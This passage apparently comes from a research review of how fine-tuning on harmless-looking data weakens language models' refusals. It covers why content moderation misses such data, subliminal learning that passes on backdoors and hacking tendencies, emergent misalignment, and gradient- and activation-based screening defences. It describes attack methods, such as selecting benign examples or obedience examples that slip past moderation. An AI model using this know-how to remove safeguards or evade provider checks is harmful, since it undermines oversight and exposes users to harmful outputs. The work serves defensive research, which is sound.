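Zhang and colleagues then gave the model the harmful requests in DirectHarm4, before and after fine-tuning it on harmless data, and measured the activations at the last token of each prompt. The compliance score rose considerably from the middle layers onwards, while the harm-perception score barely changed.

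The score did rise slightly, though, and under Zhang and colleagues' definition of the direction, a rise is a move towards "harmless". They accept that the score alone cannot rule out some loss of recognition, so they also plotted the activations in two dimensions. The harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups both before and after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the information survives inside the model, but weaker evidence that the model still treats the requests as harmful, because the two kinds of prompt also differ in subject, which alone could keep the groups apart.

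Guo and colleagues found something similar by a different method. They took the model's state at each layer, just before the first word of its answer, and converted it into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In the aligned model, refusal words overtook compliance words in the late layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, refusal words still became more probable, but compliance words rose earlier and higher.

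They also copied the final layer's state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one and recovered 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing. They infer from this that the last layer causes the failure, but the test is too weak to show this. A model computes its next word directly from the final layer's state, so copying that state should restore refusal wherever in the model the damage arose.

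Their best evidence comes from starting the fine-tuned model's answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. A fixed phrase adds no knowledge of what is harmful, which suggests the model had kept some of that knowledge. However, the base Llama 2 model also responded to supplied apologies, so the phrase may partly work by making any model continue refusing. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* offers another sign that safety survives in some form. Fine-tuned models kept the overall shape of their loss on harmful content, and the paper infers that fine-tuning displaces safe behaviour without erasing it.

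### Harmless requests that the model would have refused

Aligned models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. A training example that answers such a request teaches the model to comply where it would have refused. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues argue that openly harmful training examples do the same. In both cases, training replaces a refusal with an answer, and the model may then also answer requests that it should refuse.

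On their account, the damage depends on how far training has to move the model from refusing the request to answering it, and on whether the model can confine that change to the training prompts. If a surface cue marks those prompts, the model can learn to answer when the cue is present and keep refusing everywhere else.

To test the effect of the size of the change, Wang and colleagues made four training sets from the same 100 Alpaca examples. All four used the same harmless answers, number of examples and length of training. Only the prompts differed, so that Llama-3.1-8B refused them at different rates before training. The harmfulness scores come from the 520 AdvBench requests.

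| Share of training prompts refused before training | Harmfulness score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original examples gave 1.00. Since the answers never changed, neither their format nor their length can explain the increase. The researchers ran each condition with only one random seed, so the order of the four scores is more reliable than the gaps between them.

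A second experiment tested the surface cue. The model initially refused 94% of the prompts in one training set and 91% in another, but only the first set had a cue that made its prompts easy to recognise. After training on the first set, 5% of the model's responses to AdvBench requests lacked a refusal phrase, compared with 69% after training on the second. A third set also had no such cue, but the model had initially refused only 33% of its prompts, and 11% of responses lacked a refusal phrase after training. These were also single runs, though chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 5% and 69%.

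A customer could produce data like this in good faith. A hospital whose chatbot keeps refusing ordinary questions about drug doses would naturally collect those questions and train the model to answer them.

The account explains much less of the damage done by the examples that He and colleagues selected. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of them before training, so there were almost no refusals for training to reverse, yet the examples still did somewhat more damage than ordinary Alpaca data. Such examples damaged Llama 2 far more, but *Safety Offset Learning* does not report how many of the selected examples Llama 2 would have refused.

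### Training settings and the original safety data

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps often cause the loss of safety during fine-tuning, and they dispute the common belief that some loss is unavoidable. Better choices lowered the rate of unsafe responses below its initial 16%.

Qi, Panda and colleagues had already lowered attack success by raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps instead of starting at its full value. The success rate fell from 23.4% to 3.8% after training on SAMSum and from 15.4% to 3.3% after training on the database queries. The large early steps therefore caused most of the damage in these runs. They weren't needed for the tasks, which the model learned just as well without them.

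The same change made no difference when the training data were openly harmful (89.4% with the gradual start and 88.9% without). Gentler training cannot stop a model from learning harmful behavior shown in the data. Training on harmless examples chosen for their damaging effect might give results like those for SAMSum or like those for the harmful data, but Qi, Panda and colleagues did not test such examples.

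The damage also depends on whether training changes all the weights or only an adapter, especially when the training file is small. Guo and colleagues trained the released Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples and recorded an attack success rate of 75.4% with full training and 2.4% with an adapter. With 5,000 examples, the rates were 71.2% and 44.8%. Springer and colleagues found that when they trained an adapter on Llama-3.2-3B, the selected Alpaca examples did no more damage than random ones (scores of 1.18 and 1.31). The use of adapters may partly explain why some re-tests have found so little damage, although adapters give less protection as the file grows.

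Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, examined the earlier data that had taught the model to refuse. They suspected that refusal is more fragile when those data resemble the customer's task. Developers seldom publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own aligned models from the base versions of Llama 2. They trained some to refuse using the safety examples most similar to a given task, and others using the least similar.

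When models were fine-tuned only on harmless data, the similarity between the safety data and the task made the largest difference in the 13-billion-parameter model with 5,000 safety examples. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, that model gave harmful answers to 80.3% of the test requests if its safety data had resembled the task and to 70.0% if they had not. The corresponding figures for the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Alpaca were 44.7% and 39.7%.

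Similarity probably contributes less than these gaps suggest. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models trained on similar safety data already gave harmful answers to 16.7% of requests on average, compared with 10.3% for the others. In one comparison the effect was reversed, and the smaller model did slightly worse after training on openly harmful examples if its 5,000 safety examples had been the dissimilar ones (69.7% against 67.0%). The amount of safety data had a larger effect. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 48.7% of requests if it had learned from 1,000 random safety examples and to 29.7% if it had learned from the full set of nearly 8,000.

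*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves that overlap between safety data and task data improves the trade-off between safety and skill, which seems to contradict the result from Hsiung and colleagues. Both results can hold if they concern different stages of training. The proof covers fine-tuning that uses stand-in safety data to preserve refusal, whereas Hsiung and colleagues varied the data from which the model first learned to refuse. Overlap could help while training still includes safety data but hurt once it no longer does.

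### How far the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe the same change at different levels. The gradient formula gives the effect of a small training step on any other answer, whatever causes that effect. The first-words account places much of the effect in the opening tokens, and He and colleagues found that gradients from the start of an answer were more informative than gradients from the whole answer. The work on activations adds that the model becomes more likely to answer but keeps most of its ability to detect harm.

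The first-words account also helps explain the matched test in *Safety Offset Learning*. All four training sets had the same answers, and therefore the same opening words. But a model that is about to write "I can't" gives the opening of a normal answer a low probability, so training has to raise the probability of those tokens more. The surface cue may also explain why training on classification does so little damage despite its short, direct answers. A request to label a film review is easy to recognise, and the model can learn to answer it with one word without changing how it responds to other requests. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

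Of these ideas, only gradient similarity accounts for the examples selected in the original data-selection attack, most of which don't resemble anything the model would refuse. But it is a weak signal. Wang and colleagues compared the weight changes from harmless training with those from openly harmful training in one group of weight matrices. The similarity was 0.14 for their damaging examples and 0.11 for the harmless originals. The gap widened only when they limited the comparison to the 5% of weights on which the two harmless runs differed most.

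Mathematics is the hardest case for all of the explanations. The gradients of maths examples are almost perpendicular to those of harmful answers, and school arithmetic problems contain nothing that an aligned model should refuse. Yet He and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 41.0% after training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 GSM8K problems. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the same model on all of GSM8K for three epochs and measured 3.3%. They used a lower learning rate, larger batches and a different set of harmful requests, but no experiment has shown how much each difference contributed to the gap.

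Springer and colleagues found differences between models that training settings cannot explain. They fine-tuned all the weights of two small models on 100 random GSM8K problems and graded both with the same judge and the same requests. Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness score rose from 1.11 to 1.38, while Qwen3-1.7B's rose from 1.24 to 3.42. A provider could not have used any of the explanations to predict which of the two models was at risk.

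## Checking the content of the training data

A provider that cannot predict how much damage a training file will do can still check it for harmful text. Moderation uses a classifier, a model trained to recognise such text, to score each example, and the provider flags those that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 out of 1, the provider would flag a request for a phishing email paired with a convincing one (score 0.92) and accept a list of savings tips (score 0.02). It can then delete the flagged examples or refuse the whole job.

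Microsoft sorts harmful text into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and rates its severity as safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, customers cannot change the thresholds for fine-tuning, even if they have arranged different content filters for their own use. OpenAI may accept a file with a few violations, since its rejection message, which a user quotes in the forum post *Fine-tuning blocked*, refers to "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The user had run the file through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very low threshold, and it flagged nothing. If that account is right, OpenAI's internal check differs from the public tool that researchers test, so their results may not show what OpenAI would catch.

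### What the classifiers flagged

Moderation works well on openly harmful data. When Guan and colleagues gave 100 openly harmful examples to three open classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard flagged 91, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 94 and WildGuard flagged 95.

The few harmful examples that a classifier misses matter if the provider deletes only the flagged examples and trains on the rest. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reports that ten openly harmful examples were enough to override many of a model's safeguards. If a file contained 200 harmful examples, a classifier that misses 5% of them would leave about ten. The provider can avoid this problem by refusing the whole job, because the classifier would still flag the other 190.

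The same three classifiers flagged none of 100 harmless examples that Guan and colleagues selected for their damaging effect. Two commercial tools, Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, also gave the selected examples much lower toxicity scores and fewer flags than the harmful ones. Yet training on the selected examples damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat about as badly as training on openly harmful data.

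The zeros partly result from how the researchers prepared the data. Before selecting any examples, they used keyword searches to remove openly harmful entries, so a classifier that flagged many of the remaining examples would have been mistaken. Li and colleagues make the same point about Llama Guard and OpenAI's tool, which were built to find clearly harmful text, not harmless text with a harmful effect.

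### Why a more accurate classifier would not help

Existing classifiers label a list of savings tips "harmless". That label is correct, so a more accurate classifier would give it too.

Write $c(x,a)$ for the score that moderation gives to a prompt $x$ and answer $a$. The amount of refusal a model loses is a function of quite different things,

$$D(\theta^*, S, T),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the aligned model, $S$ is the whole training file and $T$ stands for the training settings. If the provider trains a different model on the same file, every $c(x,a)$ stays the same while $D$ can change a great deal. A score that ignores the model cannot predict both outcomes.

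In *DataShield*, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on the same 1,000 Dolly examples, those that Llama Guard rated most suspicious. Llama 3 ended up with about twice the attack success rate of Llama 3.1.

The training settings matter just as much. Guo and colleagues avoided nearly all the damage from 100 Alpaca examples by training only an adapter. The other examples in the file also matter. Guan and colleagues found that their selected examples did less damage when the file also contained safety examples, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's growing compliance to the cumulative effect of all the training examples, which contribute different amounts. A classifier that checks one example at a time can't account for the settings or the rest of the file.

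The Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated most suspicious did more damage than randomly chosen ones, so a provider could remove some damaging examples by lowering the threshold for flagging them. But an attacker can leave out even mildly objectionable examples.

A provider could also train a classifier to predict how much fine-tuning on an example would weaken a model's safety, instead of whether the example's text is harmful. To train it, the provider would first have to measure how different examples affect that particular model.

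### A content filter on a large dataset

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested content filtering on Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 examples for teaching language models to follow instructions. A judge model, Qwen 3 8B, graded each prompt and answer together from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Its rubric was strict enough to penalize mild swearing, or financial advice without a disclaimer. The team removed the worst-graded 20% and trained four models on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same models on the full dataset and on the dataset with a random 20% removed.

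They then sent each model harmful requests followed by a string of characters optimised to make it comply. The attack success rates below therefore cannot be compared with rates for plain requests. Each rate is an average of three training runs.

| Model | Full dataset | Random 20% removed | Judge's worst 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% |
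| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% |

Filtering by content left the rate almost unchanged on Qwen. Its largest improvement over the full dataset was three points, on Llama 3.1 8B, where removing examples at random gave an improvement of two points.

The filter may still have helped slightly. It gave a lower rate than random removal on all four models, both in the first test and in a second that approached each harmful goal gradually over a conversation. But seven of the eight differences were two points or less, which is within the ordinary variation between runs.

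Removing less data worked better. On Llama 3.2 1B, removing only the worst-graded 10% lowered attack success from 38.0% to 35.0%, but removing 40% raised it to 43.0%. The researchers conclude that beyond about 10%, the judge runs out of damaging examples and begins to remove ones that may support safety.

The judge may have run out of examples with worse grades even sooner. Its filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of several unrelated parts of Tulu 3, including mathematics, programming and questions about tables. Such similar rates suggest that nearly all of these examples had the same grade, and that the researchers' random tie-breaking decided which ones to remove. If the same tie-breaking applied across the dataset, the 20% of Tulu 3 that the filter removed consisted of only about 5% that the judge had graded worse and 15% chosen at random.

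A filter that ranked the same data by gradients lowered the rate on all four models, so the dataset did contain damaging examples. But nobody chose the Tulu 3 data to do damage, so this experiment concerns accidental weakening. A content judge would presumably find even less to flag in a file of harmless examples carefully selected to do damage.

Grading prompts along with answers can also remove examples that teach a model to refuse, because the requests in them are harmful. The judge removed about a third of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that includes harmful requests paired with refusals. This probably does not explain the result here, since the gradient filter removed slightly more of WildJailbreak and still improved safety.

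### Traits that pass through filtered data

Research on *subliminal learning* gives independent evidence that harmless-looking data can change a model in ways its content does not reveal. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, have it write sequences of numbers, and filter out anything that refers to owls. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone, and the student develops a preference for owls.

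The effect extends beyond number data and animal preferences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that hidden animal preferences also passed through eight other kinds of fine-tuning data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used subliminal learning to transfer a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a trigger) and a tendency to hack when acting as an agent.

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to a shift in the teacher's activations. They gave the teacher the same requests with the owl instruction and with a neutral one, and subtracted the averages:

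$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \bar h(\text{owl instruction}) - \bar h(\text{neutral instruction}).$$

When the researchers removed this shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, students trained on the numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the shift without any owl instruction, students did acquire the preference. Fine-tuning had given the students a similar shift.

The shift makes a model talk about owls and slightly changes which numbers it writes. The filter removes the talk of owls but leaves the numbers. Training on those numbers moves a student built from the same model toward the same shift, but to a person or a different model the numbers are arbitrary. As with safety-degrading examples, the effect of the data depends on which model is trained on them.

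The signal need not lie in any single example, either. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in 10,000 of the teacher's answers. They then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern within a sequence. In three versions of Pythia-160M, a small research model, the random sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%. For Pythia, then, much of the signal lay in how often each number appeared across the whole file, which can't be measured from one sequence. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue more generally that checking training examples or outputs one at a time is limited in principle.

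The main limit on subliminal learning is that it works well only when teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Tang and colleagues found some, but it was far weaker. They counted the runs in which a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and measured the typical increase in those runs.

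| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

These were all small models, and number sequences can carry little signal that different models would share. Ordinary prose can carry more, and Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text.

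The effect is also unreliable. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as apparently brittle, and *Beyond Owls* found it sensitive to the exact set-up. In one summarisation task in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, the student picked up a preference for whales almost every time but never one for giraffes. Blank and colleagues could not transfer a liking for frogs or rabbits to the Qwen model they tested.

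Subliminal learning does not explain the damage from Dolly or Alpaca. It requires a teacher model that already has the trait, in this case weakened refusals, and Dolly was written by people. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) offers a closer parallel. It selected examples from an existing preference dataset (pairs of answers, one marked as better), and training on them made models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on random examples from the same dataset. Such effects can also pass to models other than the one used to select the examples.

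The researchers in that study also analysed the selected data as a set and recovered prompts that described the hidden trait, which is useful to defenders. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method that finds and blocks hidden traits without harming the student's performance on its task. Neither method relies on finding harmful content in individual examples.

### What moderation still prevents

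Without moderation, an attacker has no reason to use harmless data. Training on the ten openly harmful examples that Stanford HAI describes cost $0.20 through OpenAI's service. A provider that rejects such files removes the cheapest and most reliable way to make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

How much harder a content check makes an attack depends on the easiest attack that still passes. The ten handwritten obedience examples from 2023 also passed moderation, so a determined customer might need only a little more thought to get past the check. A data-selection attack would look less suspicious to a careful reader, but it requires computing power, some expertise and a model to select with. If the provider's model is proprietary, the attacker has to select examples with a different model, and their effect often carries over only in part.

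Moderation also makes other safeguards more useful. For example, a gradual start to training protected a model from some harmless datasets but not from openly harmful data, so a provider that relies on it needs another way to keep harmful examples out.

Moderation of training data can block legitimate customers. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help after a fine-tuning job failed because the checks had found violence in the data. The organisation was building a classifier and needed those examples to train it. Lowering the threshold would block more such customers, and harmless examples such as a list of savings tips would still pass.

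## Screening the data by its effect on the model

To catch harmless text with a harmful effect, a provider has to estimate that effect. In *effect-based screening*, the provider runs each uploaded example through its own model, scores it by how much training on it is estimated to weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests, and removes the examples with the highest scores. A list of savings tips can score higher than a film review, even though a content classifier would pass both.

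For most of these screens, the provider compares each example with a *reference set*, a collection of harmful requests paired with harmful answers, refusals or both. Some methods compare gradients, which show the weight change directly but are slow to compute. Others compare activations, which take much less computation but predict the effect of training less well.

### Filtering only after a failed test

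Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *GradShield* that the provider first train on the whole file and test the resulting model. If the model passes, the provider releases it. Otherwise, the provider scores every example, removes the worst, trains a fresh copy on the rest and tests again. If the file does no damage, the customer loses no data, and the test is the only added delay.

Ideally, the score would measure how much safer the model would have been without the example. Write $\theta_S$ for the weights after training on the file $S$, and $\theta_{S \setminus z}$ for the weights after training on the same file without example $z$. The leave-one-out harm of $z$ is

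$$h^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Safety}(\theta_{S \setminus z})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{Safety}(\theta_S)],$$

where the averages run over chance factors such as the order of the examples. For a file of 1,100 examples, a provider would need at least 1,101 complete training runs to calculate this directly.

Hu and colleagues replace it with a single dot product, computed on the aligned model $\theta^*$:

$$h(z) = g\big(\nabla \ell(z;\theta^*)\big) \cdot \nabla R(\theta^*).$$

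Here $g$ is the gradient after the training algorithm has rescaled it, and $R$ is a measure of safety. Training moves the weights in the direction $-g$, so a positive score means a step on $z$ makes the model less safe. For example, in a model with two weights, if $g$ is $(0.3, 0.9)$ and the gradient of $R$ is $(-1, 0.5)$, the score is 0.15. At a learning rate of 0.1, the step would lower $R$ by about 0.015.

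An attack success rate has no gradient because it counts answers, so the researchers define $R$ as the model's raw score for starting its reply to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I cannot") minus its raw score for starting with "Sure". This choice relies on the finding that refusal depends heavily on an answer's first words. In their tests, the difference fell as attack success rose.

A theorem connects the two quantities. It assumes that $R$ is differentiable, that no single update exceeds a fixed bound, and that the learning rate $\eta$ is constant and small. After $n$ training steps,

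$$h^*(z) = \eta \, \mathbb{E}\big[g(\nabla \ell(z;\theta)) \cdot \nabla R(\theta)\big] + O(n\eta^2),$$

where the average covers all the weights the model passes through in training and all the harmful requests in the test. The possible error grows with the number of steps, so the theorem promises most for short, gentle training.

The practical score also uses only the starting weights and only one harmful request, and the theorem covers neither shortcut. Using one request seems reasonable, since scores from one request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average of the scores from nine others.

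To decide how many examples to remove, the provider fits a bell curve to the scores, then a mixture of two bell curves. If the mixture fits much better, the file probably contains two kinds of example, and the provider sets the cut-off between them. Otherwise it sets the cut-off at two standard deviations above the mean, which removes about 2% of a bell-shaped distribution. If the retrained model is still unsafe, the provider lowers the cut-off, and if the model is safe but poor at the customer's task, the provider raises it. After a set number of attempts, the provider rejects the job.

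In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 ordinary chat summaries with 100 bad examples and trained Llama-3.1-8B. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| The 100 bad examples | No screening | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 98% | 75% | 7% | 1% |
| Toxic conversations | 16% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
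| Obedience examples like those of 2023 | 75% | 29% | 53% | 1% |

The model summarised chats about as well with the filter as without it. The last row matters most because the obedience examples contain nothing openly harmful. Content filters left much of the damage, while filtering by the gradient score removed nearly all of it.

The paper's abstract slightly understates attack success by reporting it as consistently below 6%. The rate was 6% for the toxic conversations and 7% in a run where every harmful answer began with "I can help with this". When 90% of the file was harmful, one round of filtering left the rate at 95%, and a second reduced it to 25%.

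More importantly, Hu and colleagues never tested the method on harmless examples selected for their damaging effect. Every file combined ordinary data with openly harmful or obedience examples. They found that Alpaca as a whole scored lower than the harmful datasets, but this does not show whether the damaging examples within Alpaca score higher than the rest.

The cut-off rule may work poorly on a file made up entirely of selected examples, because it works best when the bad examples form a separate group, and such a file might have only one group. The first round would then remove about 2% of the file. The retrained model would probably fail the safety test again, and the provider would keep removing examples until the model passed or the attempts ran out. The provider's protection would then come mainly from the test.

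Scoring takes about as long as one pass of training. The researchers count this as 25% extra for a typical job of four passes, a figure that excludes the retraining.

### Compressing gradients to score a million examples

A gradient has one number for every weight in the model. Storing the full gradients for the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 would take more than 500 trillion numbers, even for a small model with 600 million weights. Reddy and colleagues instead compress the gradients with SimpleLoRIF, a simplified version of an earlier method called LoRIF.

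In each layer, the gradient is a sum of products of two vectors, one for what entered the layer and one for how the layer's output should change. SimpleLoRIF shrinks both vectors to 32 numbers by random projection, which preserves dot products on average. The layer's gradient becomes a table of 32 × 32, or 1,024, numbers. The method then approximates this table by the product of one column $u_\ell$ and one row $v_\ell$, leaving 64 numbers per layer. The similarity between two examples is

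$$s(z,z') = \sum_\ell \big(u_\ell(z)\cdot u_\ell(z')\big)\big(v_\ell(z)\cdot v_\ell(z')\big),$$

which equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients.

The largest reduction in computation came from using gradients for only the last four of the model's transformer blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up most of a language model. The gradient calculation runs backwards from the end of the model, so it can stop after four blocks. Reddy and colleagues chose four after tests on mathematics problems, in which they used gradients to predict which new questions a model would learn to answer. The predictions were noticeably worse with two blocks and hardly better with six or eight. They did not repeat this comparison with safety data.

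They scored all of Tulu 3 with Qwen 3 0.6B in 61 minutes on eight H100 processors. To do this, they grouped the reference set of 43,469 unsafe answers into clusters and compared each training example with its nearest cluster. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and named the remainder SafeTulu. The attack success rates below come from the same optimised attacks they used to compare content filters.

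| Model | Full dataset | Filtered by the gradient ranking of He and colleagues | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The content judge had lowered these rates by three points at most, so the gradients carried information that the text did not. When the attacker approached each harmful goal gradually over a conversation, SafeTulu also did best, but the rates fell by only three to seven points. Scores for knowledge, coding and mathematics stayed close to those from the full dataset, and over-refusal changed by less than four points on every model.

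Filtering helps, but only partly. Between 30% and 41% of the optimised attacks still succeeded against the three small models after filtering, even though nobody had selected the data to do damage.

### A test on emergent misalignment

Reddy and colleagues also applied SimpleLoRIF to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave far more widely. In the standard example, a model is trained to write insecure code without warning the user. It may then deceive people or give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, although nothing in the training data resembles that advice.

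They took two models that other researchers had already damaged in this way, collected the models' misaligned answers to non-coding questions, and used these answers as the reference set. They then scored 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They measured how well the scores separated the two groups with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen insecure program scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

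The AUC was 0.604 for a Qwen coding model and 0.865 for Mistral Small. The Mistral result is impressive given that the programs look so similar and the harmful answers contain no code.

But when a file arrives, the provider has only the undamaged model. On the undamaged versions of the two models, the AUC was 0.552 and 0.431, close to guessing. A provider could have used these gradients after training to investigate what went wrong, but not before training to keep the insecure code out.

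GradShield trains the model first and scores the data afterwards, so a provider whose model fails the test can score the data with that damaged model. This would not solve the problem for Hu and colleagues' score, which no longer separated good examples from bad when they computed it on a model that had already trained on harmful data. This is probably because their score measures how much further refusal would fall, and refusal can't fall much further in a model that has stopped refusing. A score based on similarity to harmful answers does not have this limit.

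### Screening by activations

A provider can obtain activations by running an example through the model, without computing gradients. Li and colleagues built their screen, LARF, on activations. They first find the layer that matters most for refusal. They strengthen or weaken one layer at a time by multiplying its weights by slightly more or less than 1. After each change, they count how many of 110 harmless but alarming-sounding requests, such as one about how to "kill time", the model refuses. If the model refused 60 requests with a layer 10% stronger and 30 with it 10% weaker, that layer's sensitivity would be $(60-30)/0.1 = 300$. The most sensitive layer was layer 13 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5.

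The reference set pairs 100 harmful requests once with harmful answers and once with refusals. At the chosen layer, Li and colleagues average the activations at the last token of each group, giving $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{refuse}}$. The score of a customer's example with activation $r(z)$ is the difference between two cosine similarities:

$$\text{score}(z) = \cos(r(z), r_{\text{harm}}) - \cos(r(z), r_{\text{refuse}}).$$

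In *DataShield*, Zhang and colleagues choose the layer without altering the model. At each layer, they measure how cleanly the compliance direction, which runs from refusing answers to complying ones, separates the two. For the same three models they choose layers 14, 14 and 19, each one layer above LARF's choice, so two quite different procedures lead to nearly the same layers.

Their score compares the customer's answer $a$ with the answer $a_0$ that the model would have given by itself:

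$$\text{score}(x,a) = \big(\bar h(a) - \bar h(a_0)\big)\cdot v,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation over an answer's tokens and $v$ is the compliance direction. An answer no more compliant than the model's own scores about zero, however compliant it is. Because generating $a_0$ for every prompt would be slow, they substitute the activation at the last token of the prompt. Averaged over whole datasets, the resulting scores matched GPT-4's ratings of compliance closely (correlations above 0.9), although agreement on averages does not guarantee agreement on single examples.

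Both papers compare their method with *SEAL* (2024), which trains a separate ranker to favour examples on which a model can train while still doing well on a large set of safe data. Li and colleagues object that such a set, with more than 100,000 entries in their tests, will itself contain safety-degrading examples. SEAL is also slow, taking Zhang and colleagues 40 hours on two processors to rank 10,000 Alpaca examples, compared with half an hour on one processor for DataShield and about ten minutes for LARF.

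Zhang and colleagues then used the rankings as a provider would. They drew 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the riskiest 20% and trained on the rest. These are the attack success rates on DirectHarm4:

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | No filter | SEAL | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 16.3% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
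| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 42.5% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 53.8% | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 43.8% | 34.8% | 26.8% |

(The table omits Qwen2.5 on Dolly, because its unfiltered results are identical to those for a different model and filter in the same paper, which suggests a copying error.)

Every filter helped in every row, and for Llama 3 on Alpaca, DataShield removed nearly all the damage. On Dolly, the filtered models still answered about half or more of the harmful requests, which is too many for any provider to release them.

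The rankings are better than this suggests. When Zhang and colleagues trained the two Llama models only on the 1,000 examples that DataShield ranked safest, attack success was between 0.8% and 3.3%, lower than before fine-tuning. The problem seems to be the large middle of the ranking, which a 20% cut leaves in place. A stricter cut would remove more of it, but the safest examples are a poor substitute for the full dataset. The answers in the 1,000 Dolly examples that LARF ranked safest for Llama 3 averaged 14 tokens, compared with 75 for the whole dataset, so they would be of little use to a customer who wanted a model to write reports.

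SEAL's results depend heavily on the test. It gave a moderate improvement in every row of the table, but in Hu and colleagues' experiment with openly harmful answers, attack success was 98% with or without it. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how well SEAL ranks examples, because their paper lists identical attack success rates for the examples SEAL ranked highest and lowest in all 18 settings, which is almost certainly a mistake in their tables.

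Screening has made less difference on data that resemble real customers' jobs. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of programming, medical questions and mathematics, and compared removing the 2,000 that LARF ranked riskiest with removing 2,000 at random. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to DirectHarm4, and only answers with the highest grade counted as successful attacks. For Llama 3, attack success fell from 28.0% with random removal to 22.0% with LARF after training on programming, from 29.3% to 28.8% on medicine, and from 18.8% to 18.0% on mathematics. Qwen2.5 gained about five points on medicine. All the models did their tasks about equally well with either kind of removal.

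The same study's results for larger models were no more encouraging. With the medical data, LARF lowered the rate only from 56.5% to 55.8% for Llama3-70B and from 36.5% to 36.0% for Qwen2.5-32B, though it achieved a larger reduction for Qwen2.5-72B, from 26.3% to 20.3%. Li and colleagues accept that filtering alone cannot fully prevent the damage and suggest combining it with safer training methods.

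### The cost of false alarms

Even an accurate screen flags mostly innocent examples if damaging ones are rare. Suppose a file holds 2,000 examples, of which 20 are damaging, and the screen catches 80% of the damaging examples but also flags 10% of the others. It flags 16 damaging examples and 198 innocent ones, so only 7.5% of the flagged examples are damaging. It misses the other 4 damaging examples.

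Removing all 214 flagged examples may be acceptable, because most customers can spare a tenth of their data. This evidence would not justify accusing the customer of an attack, however. Having staff inspect the flagged examples would hardly help, since examples that degrade safety look harmless to a reader.

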